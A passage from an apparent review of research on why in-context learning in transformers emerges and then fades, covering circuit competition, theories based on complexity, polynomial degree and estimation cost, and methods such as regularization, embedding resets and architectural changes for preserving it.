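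The first MLP is essential in M₂ because it can give each of the 100 possible pairs a code that is not the sum of separate codes for its two states. If the codes were such sums, their average would depend only on how often each state occurs, and the information about order would be lost.

To check that the task vector identifies the chain, Gibson and colleagues took it from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network then predicted the next state with the first chain's probabilities. Linear decoders recovered the chain's identity well from task vectors, but not the pair statistics.

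With a pool of 32 chains, a network restricted to the connections in the M₂ circuit kept most of its performance. With 64 or 128 chains, it needed many more connections to do so, although inserting a task vector still had the same effect.

### A race at about 94 chains

All networks begin in G₁. With few chains, they move to M₁ and then gradually to M₂, and they never learn to handle new chains well. With more chains, they jump from G₁ to G₂. Gibson and colleagues place the boundary at K₁* ≈ 94. Near it, different random starts gave very different results. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains, most either developed G₂ early or had not developed it after 50,000 steps.

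This matches the race between circuits in Nguyen and Reddy's experiments with labeled items. As in those experiments, the induction head takes about the same time to form whatever the size of the pool.

The two experiments mentioned earlier, in which Gibson and colleagues changed the speed of one circuit and left the other's almost unchanged, support this account. To slow the induction head, they used only a tenth of the gradient that trains the first layer to attend to the previous state. The boundary moved to about 190 chains. A lack of capacity cannot explain this shift, because the change does not affect the network's output for given weights and so leaves its capacity the same. To speed up memorization, they added to the second MLP's input a vector that identified the true chain, which moved the boundary to about 940.

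Network width also matters, but its effect depends on the task. When Park and colleagues made the embeddings four times as wide, the number of chains needed to see G₂ increased 16-fold, to 1,024. They suggest that a larger model memorizes the chains faster, which again fits a race between memorization and generalization. On the Omniglot task, however, Singh and colleagues found that wider models kept in-context learning for longer. The two results are compatible, since greater width can help a model memorize before it generalizes without making an established generalizing circuit fade sooner.

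The number of states in each chain also matters. With two states instead of ten, each chain has only two free probabilities to store, and G₂ almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains.

### Temporary generalization and the limit near 7,000 chains

Above 94 chains, the transformer reaches G₂ but may later drift into M₂, and its predictions on new chains then get worse. *Understanding the Transient Nature of In-Context Learning*, a 2024 workshop paper on mixtures of Markov chains, calls the time spent in G₂ the "window of generalization". It concludes that a general solution is temporary whenever gradient descent can reach a better one that fits the training distribution narrowly.

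Gibson and colleagues measured how long the window lasts. They started the clock at the sudden drop in loss when G₂ appears and stopped it when the training loss fell below the loss of the pair-based generalizing predictor, which is impossible without some memorization. The duration followed

duration ∝ (K₂* − K)^(−γ), with γ ≈ 2 and K₂* ≈ 7,000

The window therefore gets longer as K approaches K₂* and becomes infinite at K₂*. By this formula, generalization lasts four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000. Above K₂*, the network should generalize permanently.

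They attribute this upper boundary to capacity. A chain with ten states has 90 free probabilities, so 1,000 chains have 90,000, and their transformer has only about 91,000 weights. It becomes unable to store every chain accurately well before the pool reaches 7,000 chains. The experimental results are consistent with this. With more than about 256 chains, the trained networks memorized only some of the pool, and the memorized share fell steadily as the pool grew. A chain counts as memorized if the network clearly beats the generalizing predictor on it.

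To find which part of the network limits memorization, Gibson and colleagues built a simplified version of the M₂ circuit that keeps only the pair codes, the average and the final lookup. The largest pool it could usefully memorize grew roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, up to about 100 numbers. Making the first MLP deeper had almost no effect on this limit, but removing one hidden layer from the second MLP cut it about tenfold. Identifying the chain therefore seems easy compared with retrieving its probabilities.

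### How firm is the upper boundary?

The lower boundary is well established for this network, because Gibson and colleagues observed networks on both sides of it and moved it in the predicted direction with two independent changes. The upper boundary is an extrapolation, and they call it a hypothesis because the training loss keeps falling slowly, so a network that seems to have settled in G₂ might still memorize with more training.

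The estimate of 7,000 comes from fitting a curve to median durations from four random starts. The fit estimated the limit, the exponent and an additional linear term together, so neither 7,000 nor the exponent of 2 is precise. A second estimate, which doesn't use the durations, is about 5,000 chains, where the share of memorized chains would reach zero if it kept falling in a straight line. The two estimates are close enough to suggest a real limit of several thousand, but both depend on a trend continuing beyond the data.

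The simplified network is better evidence that capacity matters than it is for the figure of 7,000 chains. When its second MLP has two hidden layers, its limit is between about 1,000 and 10,000 chains. But the transformer's second MLP has one hidden layer, and with one layer the simplified network's limit is only around 100. The simplified network also trained for a fixed 400,000 steps, so slow learning could explain some of what looks like a lack of capacity.

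In the same simplified network, capacity limits do not tie each circuit to one strategy. When the task vector had about 100 numbers or more and the pool was very large, the network learned to generalize almost perfectly without an induction head. A vector that size has room for all the pair statistics, and the second MLP can read the probabilities directly from it.

The regression threshold that Raventós and colleagues found looks more like this upper boundary than the lower one, because it separates pools where further training undoes generalization from pools where it does not. Limited capacity is a less obvious explanation there. Storing 32,768 tasks of eight numbers each takes about 262,000 numbers, while the eight-layer transformer has roughly 1.6 million weights, and widening it didn't move the threshold. The network may have had room for the memorizing solution but not found it within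 the training time.

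## Why would a model generalize first and memorize later?

On a finite pool of training tasks, the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible training loss, and training does not reward good answers on tasks outside the pool. Yet many transformers first learn to handle new tasks and lose that ability only later, as they fit the pool more closely. Partway through training, they fit the pool poorly, but the rule they follow is close to the best possible one for new tasks rather than arbitrary.

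Three theories explain this order without describing the circuits inside the network. In all three, the generalizing solution comes first because it is simpler. Simpler means a shorter description in one theory, a lower-degree polynomial in another, and fewer quantities for a learner to estimate in the third.

### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, borrow an approach from cognitive science called rational analysis, which explains behavior as the best response to a problem under limits on computation. They trained transformers on three families of tasks:

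- **Urns.** Each task is an urn with fixed proportions of several kinds of ball. The model sees a series of draws and predicts the next one.
- **Linear regression.** This is the task of Raventós and colleagues, with 8 to 16 dimensions.
- **Classification.** Each task is a single item with a fixed binary label. The context holds noisy copies of many items with their labels, and the query is another noisy copy of one of them.

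For each family, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote down a memorizing predictor M and a generalizing predictor G. In classification, M looks up the query's stored label and ignores the context, while G copies the labels of similar items in the context. M therefore corresponds to in-weights learning and G to in-context learning.

They then described the transformer's output as a weighted average of the two:

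prediction = p M + (1 − p) G, where p = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

N is the number of training steps. ΔL is G's average loss on the training tasks minus M's, so it is positive when M does better. ΔK measures how much more complex M is than G. At the start of training, η is about −ΔK, so p is small and the model generalizes. The first term grows with training until it outweighs the second. The memorizing predictor has 5% of the weight at η = −3, half at 0, and 95% at 3.

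An ideal learner would accumulate evidence in proportion to N. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that a network uses its examples less efficiently, and that its loss approaches its final value as 1/N^α. Summing these improvements over N steps gives the factor N^(1−α), with the constants combined into γ.

The complexity term is

ΔK = ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

where K_M and K_G are the lengths in bits of the shortest descriptions of the two predictors. Nobody can compute such a length exactly, so the researchers compressed the program code for each predictor, together with any data it needs, and used the smallest file that four compression programs produced. The file for M includes the table of training tasks and grows with the pool. The exponent β adjusts for how costly a transformer finds complexity.

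Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the equation's only free parameters, α, β and γ, to 80% of the combinations of pool size and training time and tested the equation on the rest. They repeated this for 72 sets of 11 training runs, varying the context length, the number of dimensions and the width of the MLP. The equation explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' regression outputs, on average, and agreed with 92% of their classifications. For urns, the rank correlation was 0.97. Without α, the equation predicted memorization much too early, and without β, it penalized complexity much too heavily.

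This is a very good fit for an equation with three fitted numbers, but those numbers have to be refitted for each kind of network and task. The equation also covers only sequences from familiar tasks, and it doesn't apply early in training, before the network resembles either predictor.

Raventós and colleagues called the generalizing solution "non-Bayesian" because it isn't the best predictor for the training pool. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it can be the best choice for a learner that starts out preferring simple solutions. Carroll and colleagues found a similar trade-off using different mathematics, but their measure of complexity depends on the architecture, and they could test their account only qualitatively.

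### How long should generalization last?

The model is halfway between the two predictors when η is zero, which happens at

N* = (ΔK / (γ ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

A larger pool increases ΔK because the table of tasks gets longer. It also reduces ΔL, because a large pool resembles the distribution it came from, so the two predictors give similar answers. The exponent is greater than 1, so N* grows faster than linearly with the size of the pool. If α were 0.5, doubling ΔK/ΔL would make generalization last four times as long. As ΔL approaches zero, N* approaches infinity.

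Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on urns, with pools of up to 512 and up to 10 million training steps. The time to memorization grew faster than linearly with pool size, but for the two largest pools the networks moved toward memorization more slowly than predicted. With a constant learning rate, many networks stopped partway between the two predictors. Gradually reducing the rate brought them closer to the theory, but in one regression experiment this worked after 500 warm-up steps but not after 5,000.

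Raventós and colleagues found much slower growth, proportional to T^0.47 for a pool of T tasks. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because they timed when the network was closest to the generalizing predictor, which comes before the halfway point. They also studied regression, whereas the test of N* used urns.

The two groups do disagree about whether generalization becomes permanent above the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found. Wurgaft and colleagues object that a network can approach ridge regression while it approaches the memorizing predictor even faster. They measure relative distance, which is 0 for a model identical to G and 1 for a model identical to M:

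relative distance = ½ (1 + (distance to G − distance to M) / (distance from G to M))

Suppose G and M are 0.4 apart and the model's distances are 0.3 to G and 0.5 to M. The relative distance is then 0.25. If further training reduces the model's distances to 0.2 and 0.3, the relative distance rises to 0.375, even though the model has moved closer to G.

This is a fair warning that a model may be heading toward memorization while it still improves on new tasks. It is weaker as a refutation, because the examples have 256 and 512 tasks. Raventós and colleagues had placed the threshold for a small transformer between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, so the examples may lie below it.

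### Generalization as underfitting

According to Turnbull and Simon, the generalizing solution is roughly the memorizing solution without its more complicated terms. On this view, training moves the network only toward the memorizing solution, and the network generalizes because it has not finished learning that solution.

They studied linear regression, first with kernel regression, which uses fixed features. The input is a context of L pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a query x, and each input vector has d components and a length of about 1. Turnbull and Simon write the memorizing solution as a sum of polynomials in all these numbers. The two simplest terms that matter are

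- degree 1: μ·x, where μ is the average of the training tasks
- degree 3: (d / (L + d + 1)) (Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ − (L/d) μ)·x

The second term has degree 3 because it multiplies a label, an input and the query. It contains a crude estimate of the current task, because yᵢxᵢ is on average w/d when the true task is w. Adding the two terms largely cancels μ and leaves an estimate of about

(L / (L + d + 1)) w

This formula works for any w, including those outside the pool. With 16 examples and eight dimensions it recovers 64% of the task on average, and with 96 examples and three dimensions it recovers 96%. The degree-3 solution is therefore close to ridge regression when the context is long and noticeably worse when it is short.

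The remaining important terms, of degrees 5, 7 and so on, depend on finer statistics of the pool called higher cumulants. The first two cumulants are the mean and the covariance. The degree-5 term depends on the third cumulant, which measures asymmetry, and the degree-7 term depends on the fourth, which measures how heavy the tails are compared with a normal distribution. A normal distribution's cumulants beyond the second are zero, so a predictor for tasks from the whole distribution doesn't need these terms. A finite pool always has some irregularities, and these let the higher-degree terms pull the estimate toward the nearest training task.

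Kernel regression learns the terms in order of increasing degree, which produces three phases:

1. The model applies the average training task to every query.
2. It learns the degree-3 term and can solve new tasks.
3. It learns the higher terms, and its error on new tasks rises while its error on training tasks keeps falling.

Kernel regression would need too many samples to reach the last phase in an experiment, so Turnbull and Simon also trained two-layer networks with a frozen first layer. With eight tasks in four dimensions, the error on new tasks fell after about 100,000 to 1 million samples and rose again after about 10 million.

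The theory also explains why larger random pools of tasks help. Their mean, covariance and higher cumulants are closer to those of the full distribution, so a small pool with the right statistics should do as well. Turnbull and Simon chose four tasks in three dimensions with a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction, which places them at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A network with frozen features learned to solve new tasks almost perfectly from these four and showed no sign of memorizing them after about a billion samples. Turnbull and Simon ran this experiment only once, and the theory predicts that the network would eventually memorize the four tasks.

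### Removing the statistics that allow memorization

The same idea can be tested in transformers, which do learn features. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on 256 regression tasks in eight dimensions, with 16 examples in the context, for 300,000 steps. They adjusted every pool to have a mean of zero and the same covariance, and varied the higher cumulants:

| Pool of 256 tasks | Size of the fourth cumulant | Behavior on new tasks |
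|---|---|---|
| Random tasks | 5.2 to 5.7 | Generalizes, then memorizes |
| Symmetric, fourth cumulant reduced | 2.39 | Generalizes for longer |
| Symmetric, fourth cumulant removed | 0.002 or less | Generalizes to the end of training |

In the symmetric pools, every task w has a partner −w, so all odd cumulants are zero. The random pool also has a nonzero third cumulant, so comparing the two symmetric pools better isolates the effect of the fourth cumulant. In that comparison, its size alone seems to determine when memorization begins.

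Complexity in the sense of Wurgaft and colleagues does not easily explain the experiment. All three pools contain 256 tasks, and a symmetric pool should have a shorter description because half of it mirrors the other half. Memorization should therefore start earlier in symmetric pools, but it started later. The loss advantage of memorizing differs slightly between pools, but Turnbull and Simon conclude that the difference is too small to account for the delay.

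The runs covered about 19 million sequences, compared with 128 million in the main experiments of Raventós and colleagues, so the model might have memorized the third pool with more training. According to the theory, the sixth cumulant should eventually make this possible. The theory assumes normally distributed inputs, and Turnbull and Simon used numerical tests to confirm the order in which kernels learn the terms but did not prove it in general.

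### Counting what a learner has to estimate

Cagnetta and Christensen explain this order by how much data each solution needs. Their topic model, described in the previous section, is the same task as the urns of Wurgaft and colleagues, with words in place of balls and topics in place of urns. They derive the timing from the data alone, without fitting any parameters.

Memorizing T topics over a vocabulary of V words means estimating about TV probabilities. The generalizing rule, which adds one to each word count, is much simpler. Apart from a final rescaling, each output is a linear function of the word counts, and a table of V² numbers can describe any such function. A learner that estimates this table from N documents of L words has an excess loss of about V²/(2NL). The rule becomes useful when this excess is smaller than G, the amount by which the finished rule improves on guessing uniformly.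 The two solutions should therefore appear at about

N_general = V² / (2LG)

N_memorize = TV / L

The number of topics affects only the second formula. With 64 words in the vocabulary and 128 words per document, G is about 0.18, which gives the following scales:

| Topics in the pool | Documents needed to generalize | Documents needed to memorize |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 90 | 16 |
| 512 | 90 | 256 |
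| 8,192 | 90 | 4,096 |

With fewer than V/(2G) topics, here about 180, the network should learn the topics before it can learn the general rule. Above that number, it should generalize first, and the range of corpus sizes in which it does so grows in proportion to T. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, not exact switching points. For example, 256 documents cannot include all 512 topics.

Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-layer transformers on many combinations of T, V and L, choosing the best network size and training settings for each. When they plotted the loss against NL/(TV), the number of training words per probability to be estimated, the curves for different combinations overlapped. The loss on new topics rose steeply when this ratio was about 1. The earlier improvement on new topics didn't depend on T and followed the predicted V²/G.

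Their N counts documents in the corpus, not training steps. They trained a separate network for each point on their curves and stopped when its loss on new documents about familiar topics was lowest. The theory thus predicts how much data memorization requires, but not when it happens within one training run. That may be why their estimate is linear in T while N* grows faster than T. They also have not proved that a transformer learns the general rule by estimating V² numbers, though the match with the experiments makes this plausible.

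Cagnetta and Christensen object to the word "memorizing" because a network that has stored the T topics, rather than the N documents, can still predict new documents about those topics. They prefer "specialized", which describes the behavior better, but most of the literature still uses "memorizing".

### Where these theories and the circuit account disagree

The rival explanation is that separate circuits for generalizing and memorizing compete during training. The four accounts give different reasons for both the rise and the fall of generalization:

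| Account | Why generalization comes first | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and complexity | Its description is shorter | The lower loss of memorizing eventually outweighs its complexity |
| Underfitting | It uses only low-degree terms | The network learns the pool's higher-order statistics |
| Topic model | It has fewer numbers to estimate | The training words outnumber the pool's probabilities |
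| Competing circuits | Its circuit forms faster | The memorizing circuit reaches a lower loss and displaces it |

Transience in kernel machines and in the one-layer urn transformer counts against circuits as a general explanation.

The circuit account better explains whether generalization appears at all. When Gibson and colleagues moved the boundary for generalization by slowing the induction head, they changed neither the training data nor the two predictors, so ΔL and the compressed file sizes stayed the same. The equation of Wurgaft and colleagues could fit the change with new values of α, β and γ, but it doesn't predict it. The topic model doesn't predict it either, because it refers only to the data.

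Near the boundary, networks trained from different random starts behaved differently, both with Markov chains and with labeled items. This is further evidence for a race, because a weighted average of two predictors, with weights that depend only on N and T, would give all networks trained on the same pool about the same mixture.

These experiments concern the start of generalization, while the test with the fourth cumulant concerns its end. Both explanations may therefore be right, with the speed of the circuits determining whether a network generalizes first and the statistics of the pool determining how soon it can improve on that solution. The circuit explanation is also compatible with the cumulant test if a more regular pool gives the memorizing circuit a weaker signal to learn from. Nobody has tested this by tracking the circuits while changing the cumulants.

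Changing the size of the network doesn't distinguish between the accounts. Wurgaft and colleagues found that transformers with wider MLPs memorized more, and in their equation β fell exponentially with width, so the penalty for complexity was smaller in larger networks. Park and colleagues had found the same tendency for Markov chains and attributed it to faster memorization.

### Do the regression results apply to labeled items?

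The answer depends on whether the model memorizes rules or individual items. In the classification task of Dragutinović and colleagues, as in regression, a model that has memorized the pool of rules still needs the context. A model that has memorized the Omniglot labels no longer needs it.

Wurgaft and colleagues' classification experiments test the loss-complexity account directly on individual items. The fit was good overall, but transience was less common than in the other two families and often appeared at only one or two pool sizes. The complexity measure also failed in three settings with 16-dimensional items. Copying from the context and looking up a few stored labels take programs of nearly the same compressed size, yet the transformers strongly favored the lookup. To match this behavior, the researchers multiplied the size of the copying program by five in those settings only. Even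 then, the equation gave too little weight to memorization for some small pools. Some operations are evidently much harder for a transformer than the length of their code suggests.

The equation also omits context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), the hybrid that replaced in-context learning in Singh and colleagues' small network. There are only two labels and each context has more than 100 pairs, so both labels are nearly always present and CIWL would behave just like a plain lookup. For a test with thousands of labels, the equation would need a third predictor.

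The underfitting account is harder to apply to copying and lookup. Turnbull and Simon believe that generalizing solutions are low-degree versions of memorizing ones in other tasks too, but they show it only for regression. There, the degree-3 rule is a simplified form of the memorizing solution. Copying is not obviously a simplified form of lookup, because it depends on both the query and the context, while a stored label depends only on the query.

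The topic model is easier to apply by analogy. Its excess loss is half the number of parameters divided by the number of training words, which closely resembles the bound that Bryan Chan and colleagues used for a lookup table of labels. But no one has derived the corresponding formula for how much data a copying circuit needs.

All three theories require memorizing to have a lower loss than generalizing, but with labeled items the difference can be very small. In the classification task of Wurgaft and colleagues, it comes partly from noise. The memorizing predictor compares a noisy query with a clean stored item, while the generalizing predictor compares it with another noisy copy, so the variance of its comparison is two-thirds larger. If the copies were exact, ΔL would be close to zero, and copying would last according to the equation. Wurgaft and colleagues didn't test this because they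 kept the noise level fixed, but copying did last in Singh and colleagues' small network when they made the matching drawing identical to the query.

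## Can in-context learning be made to last?

In 2023 experiments, Singh and colleagues found that L2 regularization was the most reliable way to preserve in-context learning (ICL). L2 regularization adds the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a constant λ, to the loss, so training favors small weights. Weight decay, a closely related method, shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

In grokking, a network that has memorized its training data switches to a more general solution after much more training, and regularization can encourage the switch. The disappearance of ICL looks like grokking in reverse, so the team expected a penalty on large weights to help preserve ICL.

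### A penalty on large weights

As Singh and colleagues increased the weight penalty λ, ICL declined more slowly. At moderate values it didn't decline at all for as long as they trained, and in-weights learning (IWL) became the temporary strategy instead. They concluded that the ICL circuit needs smaller weights than the IWL circuit. This is plausible because memorization needs a separate association for each class.

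However, the regularized models showed almost no IWL. It is hard to say how much they lost, because even models without a penalty scored low on the IWL test. Their training loss also leveled off at a higher value instead of continuing to fall, although that loss includes the penalty.

With λ above 0.0001, ICL faded again and the IWL score stayed near zero. Singh and colleagues call these models over-regularized. If the models still solved the training sequences, they may have switched to context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), which the IWL test doesn't detect.

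The team also penalized one part of the network at a time. ICL lasted better when they penalized the MLP layers or the network that encodes the images, but it still faded when they penalized only the attention layers.

### Why a penalty can also end in-context learning

Nguyen and Reddy found what seems to be the opposite. In their simplified model, ICL fades only when the weights are penalized. Their one-layer transformer lost ICL when they penalized the attention weights more heavily than the MLP weights.

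The reason lies in two competing terms. Once the attention head works, it adds a logit of size w for the correct label to the MLP's logit. Let c₃ be the average of e^(−MLP logit) over the training items. It starts near 1 and falls as the MLP memorizes. With a penalty on w alone, the loss is approximately

loss ≈ c₃ e^(−w) + λw²/2

and gradient descent changes w at the rate

dw/dt = c₃ e^(−w) − λw

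The first term pushes w up, but it weakens as the MLP memorizes. The second pulls w down. They balance when w e^w = c₃/λ. For λ = 0.001, the value Nguyen and Reddy used in their simplified model, the balance moves as follows:

| c₃ | w at balance | Probability of the right label from the head alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 97% |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 85% |
| 0.001 | 0.6 | 64% |

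ICL therefore fades when c₃ falls to about λ. It may fail sooner on new items, because the MLP also gives them arbitrary scores that the head must outweigh. In separate runs, the MLP pushed c₃ below 0.00001, so even a very weak penalty could eventually end ICL. With λ = 0, the second term disappears and w keeps growing, but more and more slowly.

Nguyen and Reddy derive only the case with a penalty on w, but a simple extension allows a comparison with the 2023 experiments. Suppose the MLP's logit is a single adjustable number m with its own penalty ρ. The loss is then

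loss ≈ e^(−(m + w)) + λw²/2 + ρm²/2

Training settles where λw = ρm, where w and m are the contributions of the MLP and the attention head to the answer, and λ and ρ are the respective penalties on them. This gives w/m = ρ/λ, so if the penalty on attention is ten times the penalty on the MLP, the MLP contributes ten times as much to the answer as the attention head.

| Penalized weights | What the extended formula predicts | What Singh and colleagues found |
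|---|---|---|
| Attention only | ICL fades | ICL faded |
| MLP only | ICL lasts | ICL lasted better |
| All | ICL lasts if copying needs less weight than memorizing | ICL lasted at moderate λ |
| None | ICL lasts | ICL faded |

The choice of which weights to penalize therefore explains most of the apparent conflict, but not the last row. One likely reason for the disagreement there is how closely the query matches an item in the context. Nguyen and Reddy's query is an exact copy of a context item, and ICL also lasted in Singh and colleagues' small network when they used exact copies.

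The simplified model's two circuits also share no weights, so memorizing can't damage copying directly, as it might in a 12-layer transformer. Singh and colleagues trained with Adam, which rescales updates and can keep moving weights when gradients are tiny, whereas Nguyen and Reddy used plain gradient descent, whose updates shrink with the gradient. The formula doesn't explain why ICL faded again under a strong penalty, because raising λ and ρ together leaves their ratio unchanged.

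Nguyen and Reddy add that a penalty on the whole network is hard to analyze because the attention head's output may pass through the MLP, in which case penalizing the MLP could slow both strategies. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports a similar complication in the OLMo language models, where the effect of weight decay varied across attention matrices. That work didn't study ICL, but its result is a reason to doubt that a setting tuned on Omniglot would carry over to a language model.

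### Erasing the embeddings

Some language models give bizarre answers when asked to repeat a token that was very rare in training, although repeating a token doesn't require knowing what it means. Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, call the missing ability structural ICL. A model has it if it can still solve a task from the context when random numbers replace a token's embedding. They call the ordinary kind conditional ICL, which only has to work with the embeddings the model learned.

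The main task uses 10,000 invented nouns and adjectives. The model sees a query word and a three-word phrase of the form "dog is happy" or "is happy dog", then fills in three blanks. If the query is the noun, the answer is "happy dog dog". If it is the adjective, the answer is "happy happy happy". The model always copies its answer from the phrase, but it must first work out whether the query is a noun or an adjective.

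A model can identify a word's part of speech by storing it in the word's embedding, which is IWL, or by using the word's position, since the adjective always comes right after "is". In the main experiments, 10% of the words can be either nouns or adjectives, so memorizing gives the right answer at most 95% of the time, while using position always works. To see which strategy a model uses, Anand and colleagues swap the noun and adjective, as in "happy is dog". To test structural ICL, they use random embeddings for both words.

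When a six-layer transformer was trained on word frequencies with different amounts of skew, structural ICL appeared early and then vanished at every skew. Conditional ICL usually survived, and the model relied on it more for rare words than for common ones. At a Zipf exponent of 1.5, conditional ICL disappeared too. The model then failed on the rarest words, but its overall accuracy stayed high because those words hardly ever came up.

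This may be because the embeddings of nouns and adjectives separated into two clusters during training, and a random vector belongs to neither. Structural ICL disappeared at the same time as a simple classifier became able to predict part of speech from the embeddings.

To prevent this, Anand and colleagues adapted active forgetting from *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting* (2023), which reset token embeddings during pretraining to help language models adapt to new languages. They replaced all the embeddings with new random numbers every 1,000 steps, which erased any parts of speech stored in them and made random embeddings a normal part of training. The model learned to handle unseen tokens almost perfectly at every skew, but it lost in-weights learning entirely. Its accuracy also dropped after each reset, especially with skewed data.

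### Forgetting for a limited time

Their second method, temporary forgetting, resets the embeddings every k steps for the first N steps, then lets them train normally. By then the rest of the network can work without stored parts of speech. The embeddings of common words receive many more updates and can come to store parts of speech, while those of rare words receive few and presumably stay close enough to random vectors for the context circuit to handle.

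With an exponent of 1.5, this produced a model that used its weights for common words and the context for rare and unseen ones. Accuracy on the rarest words rose from near zero to near perfect. A larger N made the model rely more on the context, and a small N preserved structural ICL only some of the time. The method adds two settings, which the team chose by trying many combinations. Using stronger weight decay instead (0.1 rather than 0.01) barely changed the failures on rare words.

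The method also worked on a version of the task from Stephanie Chan's team that used learned tokens instead of drawings. With resets every 1,000 steps for the first 8,000 steps, a four-layer transformer kept structural ICL and, for common tokens, about 90% of the IWL that standard training gave.

Anand and colleagues then tried a variant on GPT-2 large, a language model pretrained by OpenAI. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps, giving about 10% of the tokens random embeddings at each step and restoring the originals afterward. They tested the model on syllogisms of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", with an unseen token as X, and checked whether it ranked Z above Y. Accuracy rose from 2% to 92.7%. With ordinary letters it barely changed, from 93.3% to 92.3%. The gain is large, but the test covered only one type of syllogism with two possible answers.

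It is less certain whether the benefit lasts after the resets stop. *To See the Unseen* (2026) tested active forgetting on symbolic reasoning and found that it helped with unseen tokens while the resets continued, provided the training data were diverse enough or the network had a special attention mechanism for copying. When the embedding resets stopped after the first 10,000 steps, a standard transformer's performance on unseen tokens soon collapsed.

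The paper traces the collapse to the output layer. During training, the model learns never to produce tokens it hasn't seen, and the output vectors for those tokens become nearly identical, so the model can't distinguish them. Networks with the copying mechanism kept the ability except with the smallest vocabulary, because they attended sharply enough to tell the tokens apart. Temporary forgetting may therefore need to be combined with a change in architecture.

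### Separate spaces for context and query

Chen and colleagues changed the architecture itself. In CoQE, their network with separate pathways for the context and the query, each class has a vector that is either stored or computed from the context. The class's score is the inner product of that vector with the encoded query:

score(class) = (class vector) · (query vector)

Chen and colleagues prove that standard softmax attention can't, in general, be written as a product of two factors where the context affects only the first and the query affects only the second.

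Training used two losses, one that includes the vectors computed from the context and one with only the stored vectors, which speeds up memorization. The random noise that CoQE needs during training also sets the balance between ICL and IWL, and it was increased as training went on. With a starting noise level of 3, ICL accuracy was 82% and IWL accuracy was 95%. At 5 they were 91% and 89%, and at 9 they were 86% and 73%.

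The team compared CoQE with a standard 12-layer transformer on Omniglot, using five combinations of burstiness and class skew. They also added L2 regularization or a version of temporary forgetting to the transformer. The averages were:

| Network | ICL accuracy (chance is 50%) | IWL accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 64% | 47% |
| With L2 regularization | 63% | 53% |
| With temporary forgetting | 51% | 40% |
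| CoQE | 89% | 79% |

CoQE kept its advantage in settings where the standard transformer could do only one of in-context learning (ICL) and in-weights learning (IWL). With a Zipf exponent of 2, CoQE scored 86% on ICL, while the transformer scored at chance. However, CoQE scored only 63% on IWL, compared with the transformer's 98%. With word vectors from Llama models, CoQE scored between 65% and 80% on ICL.

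The comparison puts the rival methods at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues point out that regularization may need around 10 million steps to take effect, while their Omniglot runs lasted 100,000. They also note that the forgetting method is meant for tasks with random vectors as inputs, whereas Omniglot's inputs are drawings.

CoQE shows that ICL and in-weights learning can coexist, but its runs were too short to show whether that lasts. Its ICL rose quickly, slipped between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, and then recovered. In the 2023 experiments, ICL peaked only after more than 500,000 steps.

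The design also needs a clear boundary between context and query, and its theory assumes a single answer rather than a passage. Chen and colleagues extended the approach to GPT-2 by preventing the words of an arithmetic question from attending to the given equations. After fine-tuning, this model was much better than an ordinary one at using unfamiliar equations made of letters, but the inputs to both models were simple and clearly divided.

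### Stopping at the right time

A developer can also simply stop training before ICL fades. Singh and colleagues thought in 2023 that this was the only effective way to get both ICL and IWL in one model. Early stopping also follows from Turnbull and Simon's theory, in which generalization is a stage on the way to memorization. A model stopped early misses any gains from further training, including better IWL.

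The training loss can't show when to stop training, so the developer has to run separate tests at intervals. The flip test gives an earlier warning than the standard ICL test, and in the same 2023 runs the CIWL test showed the growth of stored associations earlier than the IWL test. Neither the flip test nor the CIWL test includes unseen tokens, so a developer who cares about structural ICL needs another test with random embeddings. The developer also needs to save copies of the model during training, because a peak is recognizable only after the score has fallen.

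Singh and colleagues note that developers already often include tasks that need ICL in the validation data they use to choose training settings. But performance on different tasks can peak at different times. In the sinusoid regression of Ku and colleagues, ICL emerged after in-weights learning, so stopping early would have preserved the wrong strategy.

### Choosing the data

More classes and moderately skewed frequencies postpone the loss of ICL, and on regression tasks, removing the higher-order statistics of the task pool delays memorization. Making stored answers less reliable can also preserve some ICL. In the part-of-speech task, Anand and colleagues varied the share of words that could be either a noun or an adjective. When 1% of words were ambiguous, the model memorized almost all the unambiguous ones, but at 50% it used the context for all of them. Structural ICL still disappeared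 at every level, so ambiguity protected only the ability to use context with familiar words.

To use these findings, a developer would have to measure how often each item will recur over the whole planned run, since an item that is rare in a short run may be common enough to memorize in a long one. They would also need to know how often the context contradicts an item's usual meaning and how closely the examples in a context match the query. These statistics are easy to compute for a pool of regression tasks because each task is a list of numbers, but text has no agreed list of tasks from which to compute them.

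## Does the trade-off appear in language models and in people?

Language models trained on text show part of the trade-off. As training goes on, some rely less on context for familiar words and lose the ability to handle tokens with random embeddings. But in the models researchers have followed most closely, accuracy on ordinary few-shot tasks kept rising until training ended. People also choose between applying a rule and relying on memory, and the same data shift them in the same direction as small transformers. People and small transformers differ most when the data change partway through training.

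### Following language models through training

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Anand and colleagues used checkpoints from three MultiBERTs, which are reproductions of Google's BERT, a model that learns to fill in hidden words. They trained a simple classifier to tell whether a word is a noun or an adjective from its vector, then tested it on sentences like "The dog is happy". They compared accuracy using vectors from the seventh layer, which can include information from the context, with accuracy using the embeddings, which can't. The gap estimates how much the context helps.

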